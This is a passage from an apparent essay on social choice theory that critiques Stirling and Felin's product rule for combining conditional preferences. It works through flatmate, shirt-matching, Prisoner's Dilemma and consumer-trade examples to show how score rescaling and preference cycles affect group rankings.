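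### The same preferences with different scores

Suppose agent 1 gives Friday 0.7 instead of 0.6. If she wants Friday, agent 2 gives cooking 0.9 instead of 0.55. If she wants Saturday, he gives cooking 0.4 instead of 0.1, so he still prefers a delivery.

| Party | Joint value, first scores | Joint value, new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, cooking | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Friday, delivery | 0.27 | 0.07 |
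| Saturday, delivery | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Saturday, cooking | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both flatmates would still answer every question we asked the same way, but the group's best party has changed from a delivery on Saturday to cooking on Friday. Agent 2's own ranking has also reversed, with his marginal for cooking rising from 0.37 to 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75.

The local orderings do rule out most rankings. Whatever the scores, the chain rule puts cooking above a delivery on Friday and below it on Saturday, and it gives the two Friday parties a higher total than the two Saturday parties. Only four of the 24 strict rankings satisfy these conditions:

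1. Friday cooking, Friday delivery, Saturday delivery, Saturday cooking
2. Friday cooking, Saturday delivery, Friday delivery, Saturday cooking
3. Friday cooking, Saturday delivery, Saturday cooking, Friday delivery
4. Saturday delivery, Friday cooking, Friday delivery, Saturday cooking

The first scores give the fourth ranking and the new scores give the third. So the local orderings narrow the choice to four rankings, and the scores determine which of the four results.

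### Whether rescaling is harmless

This would be no objection if the two sets of scores expressed different preferences. But Stirling and Felin scale utilities to be non-negative and sum to one "without loss of generality", using a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every score by a positive number and adds a constant. Each of the three changes is a transformation of this kind:

- For agent 1, we doubled the scores and subtracted 0.5.
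- For agent 2 if she wants Friday, we multiplied by 8 and subtracted 3.5.
- For agent 2 if she wants Saturday, we divided by 4 and added 0.375.

Both sets of scores are non-negative and sum to one, so both are acceptable versions of the same utilities. With only two options, we can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order, and the scaling rule does not determine which pair to use.

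Rescaling agent 1's scores alone can reverse agent 2's preference about food. This matters because a defender of the theory might object to rescaling agent 2's two sets of scores separately. Before that rescaling, he cared eight times as much about the food on a Saturday as on a Friday. Afterwards, he cared four times as much about it on a Friday as on a Saturday, and this comparison may be part of his preference. Suppose we leave his scores alone and instead multiply agent 1's by 4 and subtract 1.5, so that she gives Friday 0.9. The joint values become 0.495 for cooking on Friday, 0.405 for a Friday delivery, 0.09 for a Saturday delivery and 0.01 for cooking on Saturday, which is the first ranking on the list. Agent 2's marginal for cooking is now 0.505, so he prefers cooking to delivery.

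We could remove the freedom by always giving the worst option a score of zero. Each flatmate's preferred option would then score 1, and cooking on Friday would have a joint value of 1. The joint values would be definite, but they would hardly rank the parties, because the other three would all tie at 0.

The other option is to give the numbers a meaning beyond the order of the options. We might ask each flatmate to divide 100 points between the options, and treat 60–40 and 90–10 as different answers. This seems the better choice for Stirling, and Archibald and colleagues took a similar approach when they denied that social utilities are invariant to scale. But then the scaling loses generality after all. We also need some reason to think that 60 points from one flatmate represent the same strength of feeling as 60 from the other, and Arrow's framework leaves out such comparisons between people.

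### What a preference for Friday means

A CP-net needs no scores. If we read the flatmates' statements *ceteris paribus*, agent 1 prefers Friday to Saturday whichever food they have, and only one ranking fits:

| Place | Chain rule, first scores | Chain rule, new scores | *Ceteris paribus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saturday, delivery | Friday, cooking | Friday, cooking |
| 2 | Friday, cooking | Saturday, delivery | Friday, delivery |
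| 3 | Friday, delivery | Saturday, cooking | Saturday, delivery |
| 4 | Saturday, cooking | Friday, delivery | Saturday, cooking |

The chain rule also gives the third column when agent 1 scores Friday at 0.9, so the two methods can agree. They differ in how much "Friday rather than Saturday" implies about her ranking. In a CP-net, it means that a Friday delivery beats a Saturday delivery. Under the chain rule, it means only that the Friday parties have the higher total. A Saturday delivery beats a Friday one under both sets of scores in the table.

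Stirling has a reasonable reply. Agent 2's preferences depend on which day agent 1 wants, whereas in a CP-net they would depend on which day the party is. If the joint function ranks pairs of wishes, it needn't be consistent with a *ceteris paribus* preference about parties. But the flatmates still have to hold a party, and the theory's advice on that is based on the same four numbers.

Another reading comes from the study of words like "ought". In *A problem about preference*, Gillies starts from local preferences of the form "b is better than not-b, given a" and describes a standard way to build a global ordering from them: one outcome is at least as good as another if it complies with every local preference that the other complies with. An outcome complies with a preference if it satisfies it or if the preference's condition doesn't apply. For the flatmates, cooking on Friday complies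 with all three statements and comes first. A Saturday delivery violates only the preference for Friday, while cooking on Saturday also violates the preference for a delivery, so the delivery ranks higher. A Friday delivery violates only the preference for cooking on Friday, so we can't compare it with either Saturday party, and the same three statements now give a partial ordering.

Gillies thinks this method leaves too many pairs uncompared. Suppose it is better to go to the pub than not, but better not to go if it is Sunday, and today is Sunday. One clearly ought to stay away. But going violates one preference and staying away violates the other, so the method can't rank the two options. We might give priority to the more specific preference, but which one is more specific can depend on the facts. Suppose it is better to go if Alex goes, and better not to go if Chris goes. Neither condition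 is narrower than the other until we learn that Chris goes only if Alex does. Gillies concludes that we must either give up the direct link between obligation and preference or rethink what preferences can be.

People who say "I'd prefer c, given a" have therefore not said enough to determine a global ordering, even when they are clear about c and a. Combining such statements requires interpreting them first, and the chain rule is one of several possible interpretations.

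### Influence in reverse

Stirling and Felin multiply mainly to get framing invariance, the requirement that the joint result be the same whichever agent we take first. When we began with agent 2 in the original example, agent 1 came out preferring Saturday by 0.57 to 0.43 if agent 2 wanted a delivery, although we had described her as uninfluenced by him.

Stirling and Felin accept that nobody can impose the condition on people "without justification". They still think it reasonable for many relationships, especially where people are coordinating or need to compromise. They require only that the reversed version exist in principle.

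If the condition requires only that a set of numbers exist, we can always meet it as long as agent 2's marginals are not zero. We divide the joint values by those marginals, which gives a set of scores for agent 1. This also works for a manager who never listens to her employee, although Stirling and Felin count her as an exception.

Requiring the reversed scores to describe what agent 1 would actually want is a very strong condition. Suppose agent 2 doesn't influence her, so she gives Friday 0.6 whatever he wants. Each joint value is then her fixed score multiplied by his unconditional score, and dividing by her score gives the same result for Friday as for Saturday. So his preferences don't depend on hers either. Between two people, the condition therefore allows only mutual influence or none. It rules out the example Stirling and Felin used to introduce conditional preferences, in which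 a manager ignores an employee who listens to her.

Hofmeyr and Ross, who call the condition exchangeability, accept that influence runs both ways. In their example, the chair of a company board influences two members, but no arrow in the diagram leads back to her. They use Bayes' rule, the division we have just done, to calculate how a member's wishes affect the chair's. They think this makes up for much of what the theory loses by forbidding loops of influence.

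But the calculated influence also depends on the arbitrary scores. If agent 2 wants a delivery, agent 1's score for Saturday is 0.57 with the first scores, 0.72 with the new ones, and 0.18 if she gives Friday 0.9. She changes her mind for his sake in the first two cases but not in the third, although her stated preference is the same in all three.

Probability theory allows a conditional probability to be reversed, but the reversed probability concerns evidence, not influence. Rain causes traffic jams, so hearing about a jam makes rain more likely, but the jam doesn't cause the rain. Similarly, if the flatmates' scores were probabilities of what each of them wants, news that agent 2 wanted a delivery would be evidence that agent 1 wanted Saturday, but it would not give agent 1 a reason to want Saturday. Hofmeyr and Ross treat the reversed number as influence, which the arithmetic alone does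 not support.

### What the proof uses

The proof of the aggregation theorem requires a weaker condition than reversal. It only groups three agents in two ways, and in both of them agent 1 influences the others and nobody has to influence her. Stirling and Felin could therefore drop the reciprocity requirement and still apply this part of the proof to the manager and her employee.

Regrouping has its own drawback, because the same function F applies at every step, whether it combines two people or a pair and a third person. This rules out an ordinary average. Take scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.4, whereas starting with the last two gives 0.55. Weighting each subgroup's average by its number of people would give about 0.47 for every grouping, but F can't do this because its only inputs are the scores. Someone who wanted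 each member to count equally in an average would have a good reason to reject the premise.

From here the proof relies on Cox's solution to the associativity equation, which requires F to be differentiable. This condition excludes at least one serious rival to multiplication, the rule that the joint value is the lower of the two scores. Regrouping the scores doesn't change the result under this rule, and raising a score never lowers it, so the rule satisfies monotonicity and the form of framing invariance that the proof uses. But it isn't differentiable where the two scores are equal. A designer who thinks a plan should be judged by its least enthusiastic supporter's score would be unlikely to give up the rule for that reason.

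Differentiability still leaves the choice of f in Cox's general solution. Stirling and Felin take f to be the identity, but another continuous, increasing f is exp(1 − 1/x), set to 0 when x is 0. It gives

F(x, y) = xy / (x + y − xy)

when both scores are positive. We can apply all three rules to the flatmates' first scores:

| Party | Product | Lower score | xy / (x + y − xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
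| Friday, cooking | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Friday, delivery | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Saturday, delivery | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Saturday, cooking | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

Each rule produces a different ranking. Cox did not have to choose f, because he only wanted to show that we can relabel reasonable degrees of belief as probabilities, but here the relabelling changes the ranking.

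### Summing to one

The product is the only non-decreasing rule whose joint values sum to one for any number of options. Suppose agent 1 gives one of her options a score of x. However agent 2 divides his total of 1 among his own options, the joint values that use x must keep the same total, since the rest of the table hasn't changed. If he moves 0.1 from one option to another, one joint value must therefore lose exactly what the other gains. So the joint value is a straight-line function of his score and, by a similar argument, of hers. With two options each, (x + y)/4, where y is agent 2's score, also gives a total of one, but with three options each it gives 1.5.

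The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a similar argument for beliefs in 1949, which *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 2011; first published in 1999) sets out in detail. Reichenbach assumed that if two events exclude each other, one's belief that either will happen is the sum of one's beliefs in each. That is natural for beliefs, because exactly one of a full list of possibilities will come true. A parallel for preferences is hard to find. For example, a diner who gives fish 0.5 and chicken 0.5 does not want "fish or chicken" twice as much as she wants fish.

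The scaling can therefore support the whole argument for multiplication without Cox's theorem, but it then needs a justification. It also has the awkward consequence that dividing one option into two can change the group's choice. Suppose the delivery could be pizza or curry, and agent 2 likes each exactly as much as he liked "a delivery". To keep his scores summing to one, he has to reduce them all. Cooking on Friday then has a joint value of 0.23, each Saturday delivery has 0.19, and each Friday delivery has just under 0.19. If he instead splits the delivery's old score equally between pizza and curry, each Saturday delivery gets 0.18, against 0.33 for cooking on Friday. Either way, the group's best party moves from Saturday to Friday.

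### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's theorem has a gap when the number of possibilities is finite. Cox supposed that one's belief in two things together depends only on one's belief in the first and in the second given the first, through some function F. When three beliefs form a chain, F must give the same result whichever pair is combined first. But with finitely many events, only some triples of numbers form such a chain, so this requirement doesn't cover the rest.

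Halpern builds an example with 12 possibilities in four groups of three. The weights inside the groups are in these proportions:

| Group | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 |
| 4 | 3 − δ, 2 + δ, 14 |

Here δ is a tiny number, which he includes only when measuring beliefs relative to the whole of group 4 or something larger. The numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 can be combined in two ways. Combining the first two gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (group 3). Combining the last two first gives 5/19 (group 2), but combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 (group 4). The two results differ, so no associative F fits these beliefs, and no relabelling turns them into probabilities. Each step happens in a different group, so the person never faces the full chain and never contradicts herself. F can still be infinitely differentiable and strictly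 increasing for positive values.

In their proof, Stirling and Felin likewise show that two groupings must agree for the scores in a particular network, and then treat the associativity equation as holding for all numbers. Two flatmates have no third person to regroup, so their own scores don't constrain F in this way. Stirling and Felin cover this case by adding a dummy agent with only one option, but that agent's score is always 1, so it doesn't supply the missing triples of scores.

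*The Cox Theorem* describes Cox's step as a logical mistake. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdraws his earlier suggestion that Cox had overlooked the problem, since Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumed associativity for all values, but Halpern still finds the assumption strong. One of his several proposed repairs requires a single F to work across a large family of finite situations, which together contain chains with values as close as we like to any three numbers.

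This repair suits Stirling better than it suits Cox, because a person might reasonably combine her beliefs differently in different settings, but an engineer wants one rule that works for whatever team she builds next. If Stirling states explicitly that F must work for all possible groups, Halpern's counterexample does little to weaken his theorem. The choice of f and the meaning of the scores would still be unsettled.

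### An argument from sure losses

Stirling and Tummolini give a different argument for multiplication. They want to guarantee that no agent is "subjugated". An agent is subjugated if, whichever outcome she likes best, the group's joint value is lower when she conjectures that outcome than when she conjectures any other, whatever everyone else conjectures. Merely having a preference would then be enough for her to make the group function worse. They say subjugation is mathematically equivalent to a Dutch book, and conclude that it is impossible if and only if preferences conform to the axioms of probability.

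A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. She pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She has spent £1.20 and gets back £1 either way. Probabilities that obey the axioms of probability prevent such a loss.

To connect the two ideas, Stirling and Tummolini imagine a gambler who buys two bets, each costing more than 50 cents and paying $1 if it wins. The first wins if an agent prefers a certain outcome, and the second wins if the group ranks that outcome lower when she conjectures it. They say the gambler always collects $1 and so always loses money, but he collects $1 only if exactly one of the events occurs. In subjugation both occur, so he collects $2. The bets therefore don't show that the two ideas are equivalent.

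The conclusion is also too strong, because adding the flatmates' scores would protect them just as well. Agent 2's scores sum to one for either day, so agent 1's favourite day has the higher total joint value across agent 2's options, whether we add or multiply. Her favourite must therefore have a higher joint value than the other day for at least one of those options. With the new scores, addition ranks a Friday delivery third and multiplication ranks it last, and neither rule subjugates anyone. Hofmeyr and Ross attribute the protection to monotonicity, which many rules satisfy, and this seems more accurate.

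Even a valid version of the argument would be hard to apply to preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the classical argument assumes a link between a person's degrees of belief and the odds at which she would bet. Preferences have no such link. Agent 2 scores a Saturday delivery at 0.9, but he would be foolish to pay 90p for a ticket worth £1 if they order one, unless he also thinks it 90% likely that they will. Because the price he should pay depends on what he expects to happen, he could score both delivery and cooking at 0.9 without losing money.

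The nearest equivalent for preferences is the money pump, which takes money from people whose preferences form a cycle. Any rule that gives each party one number produces a ranking without cycles, so the money pump can't help the group choose between ways of combining scores. Whether the group adds the scores, multiplies them or takes the lower one, the dean with his three contracts couldn't make money from it.

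Stirling's case is stronger if it rests on fairness rather than betting. It is reasonable to demand of any group that no member's wishes automatically count against her, and *Theory of Conditional Games* already treats "praxeological" coherence, which concerns action, separately from epistemological coherence. The demand is also modest. The two colleagues whose favourite project came last in the group utility were not subjugated in Stirling's sense, since each would have raised the joint value by conjecturing what she liked best.

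## When conditional preferences form cycles

Stirling and Felin prove their theorem only for acyclic networks. But people often influence each other, and their conditional preferences may then not fit any ranking.

### Matching and differing

Allan Gibbard, who proved the theorem about oligarchies, gave the standard example in 1974. Two people each choose a colour, and one wants to match while the other wants to differ. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, tells the story with white and blue shirts. Suppose Mia wants to match, Dan wants to differ, and both are wearing white:

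1. Dan would rather wear blue, so that they differ.
2. With Dan in blue, Mia would rather wear blue too.
3. With Mia in blue, Dan would rather wear white.
4. With Dan in white, Mia would rather wear white, which puts them both in white again.

WB stands for Mia in white and Dan in blue, and WW, BW and BB follow the same pattern. A ranking that respected all four preferences would put WW above BW, BW above BB, BB above WB, and WB above WW. By transitivity, WW would be above itself, so no such ranking exists.

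Mia and Dan each have consistent preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, use the same example and give each person a complete ranking of the four outcomes. Mia's is WW, BB, WB, BW, and Dan's is WB, BW, WW, BB. The cycle comes entirely from each person's preference depending on what the other does. It differs from the three friends' majority cycle because nobody votes and each person decides only about one shirt. It also doesn't need an outcome that both people prefer, whereas the cycle between Lewd and Prude did. *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* defines a kind of unconditional preference that rules out all cycles of this sort, as long as the group doesn't also have to respect unanimity.

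Game theorists call this situation matching pennies. Peleg proves that it has no stable outcome under any procedure that gives each person control over only their own shirt. Suppose the outcome is that both wear white. Mia has no move that guarantees a match, because her right covers only her own shirt. So whatever she does, Dan has a move that produces a mismatch, which he prefers. The same argument works for the other three outcomes, except that Mia makes the move if the shirts differ.

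The cycle would end if one of them chose first. But whoever chose second, having seen the other's shirt, could always get the result they wanted, whether that was Dan differing or Mia matching. Peleg points out that this gives the second person more than the right to choose a shirt. Stirling's acyclic networks avoid the cycle in much the same way, by including someone whose preferences don't depend on anyone else's.

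Peleg doesn't regard the example as a paradox. The two could choose at random, and if both toss coins and care only about whether the shirts match, neither can gain by changing. Pattanaik and Xu go further and deny that free choices should fit a ranking. Suppose neither person knows what the other wants. If each picks the shirt whose worst outcome is less bad, both wear white. If each picks the shirt whose best outcome is better, Mia wears white and Dan wears blue. The result changes although their preferences don't, so no rule based on preferences alone could give the right answer in both cases. Pattanaik and Xu think we should expect this if people choose their own shirts. Their view of the right to choose seems correct, but accepting it means giving up on a group ranking.

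Saari and Petron (2019) interpret the cycles in Sen's theorem as signs that one person's choice is creating difficulties for another. This fits Mia and Dan because every change of shirt that pleases one of them displeases the other. One of their remedies is to let people decide a matter only if their choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. Here, that would mean giving up the right to choose a shirt that annoys somebody, which most people would want to keep.

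### When improving moves fit a ranking

We can test any finite game for this problem. In a move, one player changes her action while the others keep theirs, and the move is improving if she prefers the result. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that a finite game has a function that rises with every improving move exactly when no series of improving moves returns to its starting point. Such a function ranks all outcomes consistently with every player's strict preferences about her own actions, given what the others do. The result holds because any finite set of strict comparisons fits into one ranking exactly when it contains no cycle.

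A game that passes the test always has an equilibrium. Unlike Mia and Dan, who would keep switching forever, its players must eventually run out of improving moves, and at that point nobody wants to change their choice.

Ties require a stricter test. Suppose Dan still wants to differ from Mia when she wears blue, but doesn't mind what he wears when she wears white. Only one strict ranking now fits both players' strict preferences: WW, BW, BB, WB. But it puts WW first and WB last, even though Dan is indifferent between them. An ordinal potential is a function that also respects ties, so it rises when the player who moves gains and stays the same when she is indifferent. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, prove that a game with a countable number of outcomes has an ordinal potential exactly when it contains no weak improvement cycle. Such a cycle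 is a series of moves that returns to its start, in which no player who moves loses and at least one gains.

If there are uncountably many outcomes, Voorneveld and Norde need a further condition, because an ordering can exist even if no numerical function represents it. Norde and Patrone, in *A potential approach for ordinal games*, don't need this condition because they look for an ordering instead of a numerical function. They find one for an example of Voorneveld and Norde's that has no potential function. So whether a ranking exists depends on whether there are cycles, and numbers are only a convenient way to record the ranking.

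A game can contain cycles and still have a stable outcome. Suppose Mia and Dan can also stay at home, each would rather stay at home if the other does, and Dan would rather stay at home than match Mia. They could keep changing shirts for ever. But if Dan ever stays at home instead of changing, Mia will too, and then neither will want to go out. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* studies games like this, in which some series of improving moves leads to an equilibrium from every starting point, though other series may cycle. These include every game in which players take turns and can see all the earlier moves. A scheduler that forbids certain moves can guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium, but somebody has to decide which moves to forbid, just as somebody has to decide to let Dan choose second.

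### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Even when a ranking exists, it may be a poor guide to what the players want. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the first player's first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| First defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the number of defectors is a potential. It ranks mutual defection first and mutual cooperation last, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every other ranking that fits the improving moves has the same top and bottom, so choosing a different function would not help.

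We can see what has gone wrong by splitting each payoff into two parts. A player gets 1 for defecting and 5 if the other player cooperates. The second part is larger, but it is the same whichever action she takes, so it cancels out when she compares her own actions. If each player lost 5 instead of gaining 5 when the other cooperated, mutual defection really would be the best outcome for both, and the potential would be the same. Preferences of the form "given what you do, I would rather do this" leave out how much each person cares about what the other does.

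We could try to correct this by adding the comparison both players agree on, that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. But the improving moves already rank those outcomes the other way, so adding it creates a cycle. Peleg identifies this as Gibbard's second paradox. Lewd and Prude are in the same position. If there were two copies of the book, so that both men could read it, and each man most wanted the other to give way entirely, they would be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Lewd cooperates by not reading and Prude cooperates by reading.

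A group ranking here can respect the players' conditional preferences or their unanimous preference, but not both. The potential is useful for predicting where self-interested players will end up. But if it is read as a ranking of what the two players want together, it violates unanimity, a condition that most critics of Arrow accept. This failure doesn't depend on any of the numerical assumptions behind Stirling's product.

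The potential in this example is also exact, meaning that it rises by the same amount as the payoff of the player who moves. Yildiz changes one number, giving the second player 2 instead of 1 for mutual defection. From mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the players' gains now add up to 3 (1, then 2) if the first player defects first, but 2 (1, then 1) if the second does. Since the total depends on the route, no exact potential exists. The same ranking of outcomes still fits, because a ranking only has to match the direction of each gain, and every improving move still leads towards mutual defection.

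### Small trades that do not add up

A single person's preferences can fail in the same way. Economists usually describe a consumer with a utility function over bundles of goods, but we might know only which small trades she would accept at each bundle. The integrability problem is whether those local trade-offs come from one ranking of all bundles.

Suppose a woman has *x* kilos of bread, *y* kilos of cheese and *z* litres of wine. She values a little more bread in proportion to the wine she has to go with it, a little more cheese in proportion to her bread, and a little more wine in proportion to her cheese. Her marginal values are then

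g = (z, x, y)

for bread, cheese and wine. Only their ratios matter, because they determine the rates at which she will trade one good for another. These are reasonable tastes, and at every bundle she can compare any two small changes.

Now let her make three trades, each at rates that leave her exactly indifferent at every moment:

| After | Bread | Cheese | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
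| Trading bread for cheese | 0.37 | 2 | 1 |
| Trading cheese for wine | 0.37 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Trading wine for bread | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

She has lost two fifths of her bread and gained nothing. No ranking can represent her preferences, because it would have to place the first and last bundles level, yet also place the first higher, since she always values more bread. If every rate had been slightly in her favour, she would have strictly preferred each trade and still ended up with less, as the dean's recruit did.

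There is a test that doesn't require us to find such a loop. If a smooth utility function *u* exists, the marginal values at each bundle must be proportional to its slopes in the three directions. The factor of proportion may vary from bundle to bundle, since only ratios matter. For three goods, this requires

g · curl g = 0

where the curl measures how far the marginal values circulate around each point. It has three components, each of which compares two cross-effects:

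curl g = (∂g₃/∂y − ∂g₂/∂z, ∂g₁/∂z − ∂g₃/∂x, ∂g₂/∂x − ∂g₁/∂y)

The slopes of a function have no curl, because the order in which we vary the bread and the cheese makes no difference. Multiplying the slopes by a factor that varies from point to point can introduce curl, but only at right angles to *g*, so g · curl g is still zero.

For the woman with the bread, cheese and wine, each component of the curl is 1 − 0 = 1. The product is therefore

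g · curl g = z + x + y

which is positive whenever she has some of each good. So her trade-offs don't fit a ranking even in a small region around any of these bundles.

Her marginal values depend on each other in a loop, but a loop doesn't by itself rule out a ranking. The utility function *xyz* gives a ranking even though the marginal value of each good depends on the other two. Mutual dependence is compatible with a ranking if the cross-effects agree, as with the diner who wants the wine to match the main course. The condition always holds with only two goods, so the problem first appears with three.

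Giovanni Antonelli published conditions of this kind in 1886, but few economists noticed. Vilfredo Pareto overlooked the problem until the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed it out in 1906. Pareto then suggested that a person's enjoyment might depend on the order in which she consumes the goods. That may be true, but the order is then part of the outcome, and a ranking of bundles leaves it out. In 1950, Paul Samuelson connected the problem with the consistency of a consumer's purchases.

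In 1971, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa started from what a consumer buys at each set of prices and each income. In their version, once she is compensated for any price change, the effect of the price of bread on her demand for cheese must equal the effect of the price of cheese on her demand for bread. They recover a utility function from this condition, a second condition on how demand responds to prices, and some technical assumptions. Debreu's 1972 treatment starts from the direction of the trade-offs at each bundle, as the example does.

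For games with smooth payoffs, Yildiz gives a similar test for an exact potential. The effect of Dan's action on Mia's marginal payoff from her own action must equal the effect of her action on Dan's marginal payoff from his. If this holds for every pair of players, adding up the small gains of whoever is moving gives the same total along every path, and that total is the potential. This test is stricter than the one for a consumer because it uses the sizes of the gains, not just their ratios.

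Few people could state their trade-offs at every bundle. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, describes a program that works with whatever statements a person makes. A laptop buyer might tell it that weight is more important than price, or that he prefers a light $1,700 machine with a 12-inch screen to a heavier $1,800 one with a 14-inch screen. If he says that colour is five times as important as price, the program requires his utility function to rise five times as fast in the direction of better colours as in the direction of better prices.

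This approach assumes that the shopper has a utility function and looks for one that fits. The assumption is safer if he says little, because many functions usually fit a few statements. Conflicts arise for the woman with the bread, cheese and wine because she gives an exact rate for every trade at every bundle. The more she specifies, the less others have to fill in, but the more likely her statements are to conflict.

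### Measuring the cyclic part

If pairwise comparisons have strengths, we can measure how far they are from fitting a ranking. A method called Hodge decomposition splits the comparisons into a part that comes from differences between the options' scores and a part made up of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues applied it to rankings in 2011, and Ozan Candogan and colleagues applied it to games in the same year.

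Suppose Dan gets 4 units of satisfaction from differing and 1 from wearing blue, and Mia gets 4 from matching and 1 from wearing white. We choose scores for the four outcomes so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the gains from the moves, minimising the sum of the squared errors. For a single loop, the cyclic part is the total gain divided equally among the moves, which here is 16/4 = 4. The differences between scores account for the rest of each gain.

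| Move | Who moves | Gain | From the scores | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW to WB | Dan | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| WB to BB | Mia | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| BB to BW | Dan | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| BW to WW | Mia | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If we give WW a score of 0, WB gets 1, BB gets 0 and BW gets −1. The scores rank the outcomes by how many people are wearing their favourite colour. The cyclic part is exactly the satisfaction from matching and differing, which no ranking can represent. Squaring and adding the numbers in each column gives 68 for the gains, 4 for the scores and 64 for the cyclic part, so the cyclic part makes up 94% of the total. Someone could still use the scores to choose WB, but the scores leave out nearly everything Mia and Dan care about.

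A ranking can still fit preferences that have a cyclic part. If each person's favourite colour were worth 6 instead of 1, the cyclic part would still be 4 on every move, or 31% of the total by the same measure. But Dan would always wear blue and Mia would always wear white, so the improving moves would contain no cycle. In Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the gains around the loop add up to 1, so the cyclic part is only a quarter of a unit on each move, too little to reverse any preference.

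The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no cyclic part. Candogan and colleagues put payoffs that don't depend on a player's own action into a separate "nonstrategic" component, which here includes the 5 units she receives when the other player cooperates.

Checking options three at a time is enough to detect inconsistency if every pair has been compared, because any longer cycle of strict preferences then contains a cycle of three. But Mia and Dan's moves compare only neighbouring outcomes, so no three outcomes are all compared with one another, and this check would miss the one cycle, which has four steps.

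The method also needs a common scale for different people. Suppose we multiply all Mia's numbers by ten, which doesn't change her preferences if only her own scale matters. The gains around the loop become 5, 30, 3 and 50, and the best-fitting scores become 0 for WW, −17 for WB, −9 for BB and −28 for BW. WW now ranks first, and WB drops from first to third. As with Stirling's product, the ranking depends on how we compare one person's feelings with another's.

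The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player or strategy one number, so it cannot represent a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors. It can also misplace strategies that aren't part of a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori, 2023) shows that Elo does preserve transitive relations if we first transform the results suitably. It also characterises transitive games as a weak variant of ordinal potential games. The wins and losses can therefore fit a ranking even when Elo ratings computed from the untransformed results put the strategies in the wrong order.

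### Updating around a loop

Stirling accepts loops of influence and lets people go round them until their preferences settle. In his example (Stirling 2016, *Deliberation*), Larry, Curly and Mo are choosing between a French and an Italian restaurant. Curly wants the opposite of what Larry wants, Mo the opposite of what Curly wants, and Larry the opposite of what Mo wants. Larry announces that he favours French food, so Curly favours Italian, Mo favours French, and Larry changes his mind. They continue until their scores stop changing. By then all three are indifferent, so they toss a coin.

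Stirling distinguishes this influence cycle from a preference cycle. Each man changes his mind in response to another, which Stirling regards as a form of deliberation, but nobody prefers French to Italian and Italian to French at the same time.

The chapter's story has a simple mathematical version. Suppose each man gives 0.8 to the restaurant that the man before him doesn't want and 0.2 to the other. We start with Larry giving French food a score of 1, and work out each man's score by averaging, as we did for the flatmates' marginals:

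| Round | Larry's score for French | Curly's | Mo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Each man's score is 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the previous man's, on the opposite side, so all the scores approach 0.5. Because the scores sum to one, this is a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. Such a chain approaches the same limit from any starting point if, after some number of rounds, every option is certain to have a positive score.

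Stirling's method works only if people respond to each other without simply obeying or opposing. If each man gave his whole score to the restaurant that the man before him didn't want, Larry would switch between French and Italian forever. If each wanted exactly what the man before him wanted, the scores would settle at once, but they would depend entirely on how Larry began.

When the scores do converge, they settle at values that another round of listening would leave unchanged, and these don't depend on where anyone started. If Larry had begun by favouring Italian food, the result would have been the same, so the limit reflects the pattern of influence rather than a compromise between the men's original wishes. That makes it an odd model of deliberation, in which people normally keep some of their reasons. Stirling and Tummolini mention an older approach that avoids this by making a person's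 adjusted payoff a weighted mixture of her own original payoff and those of the people who influence her.

The limit can also be indifference when agreement is easy. Suppose two friends each give 0.8 to whichever restaurant the other wants. Their preferences form a loop but no cycle, since both would be happy eating French food together or Italian food together. Repeated updating still leaves each of them indifferent, just like the three men who can't all be satisfied. The friends can eat together if they toss one coin to decide for both, but if each acts on their own indifferent preferences, they may well end up in different restaurants.

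We can apply the same method to Mia and Dan by letting their wishes influence each other. Suppose Mia gives 0.8 to whichever colour Dan wants. Dan likes blue a little more than white, so he gives blue 0.9 if Mia wants white, and white 0.7 if she wants blue. Let *m* and *d* be their scores for blue. At the limit,

m = 0.2 + 0.6d
d = 0.9 − 0.6m

which gives *m* = 0.54 and *d* = 0.57. Each now has a settled ranking of the two colours, with blue slightly ahead. But if they both wear blue, Dan will want to change. Updating has settled their scores without removing the cycle in what they would do.

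Nor does it determine a group ranking. In their example of two people meeting at a doorway, Stirling and Tummolini have each person treat the other as the one whose preferences come first. If we use the limiting scores in this way and multiply, we get two different joint functions:

| Shirts | Mia first, then Dan given Mia | Dan first, then Mia given Dan |
|---|---|---|
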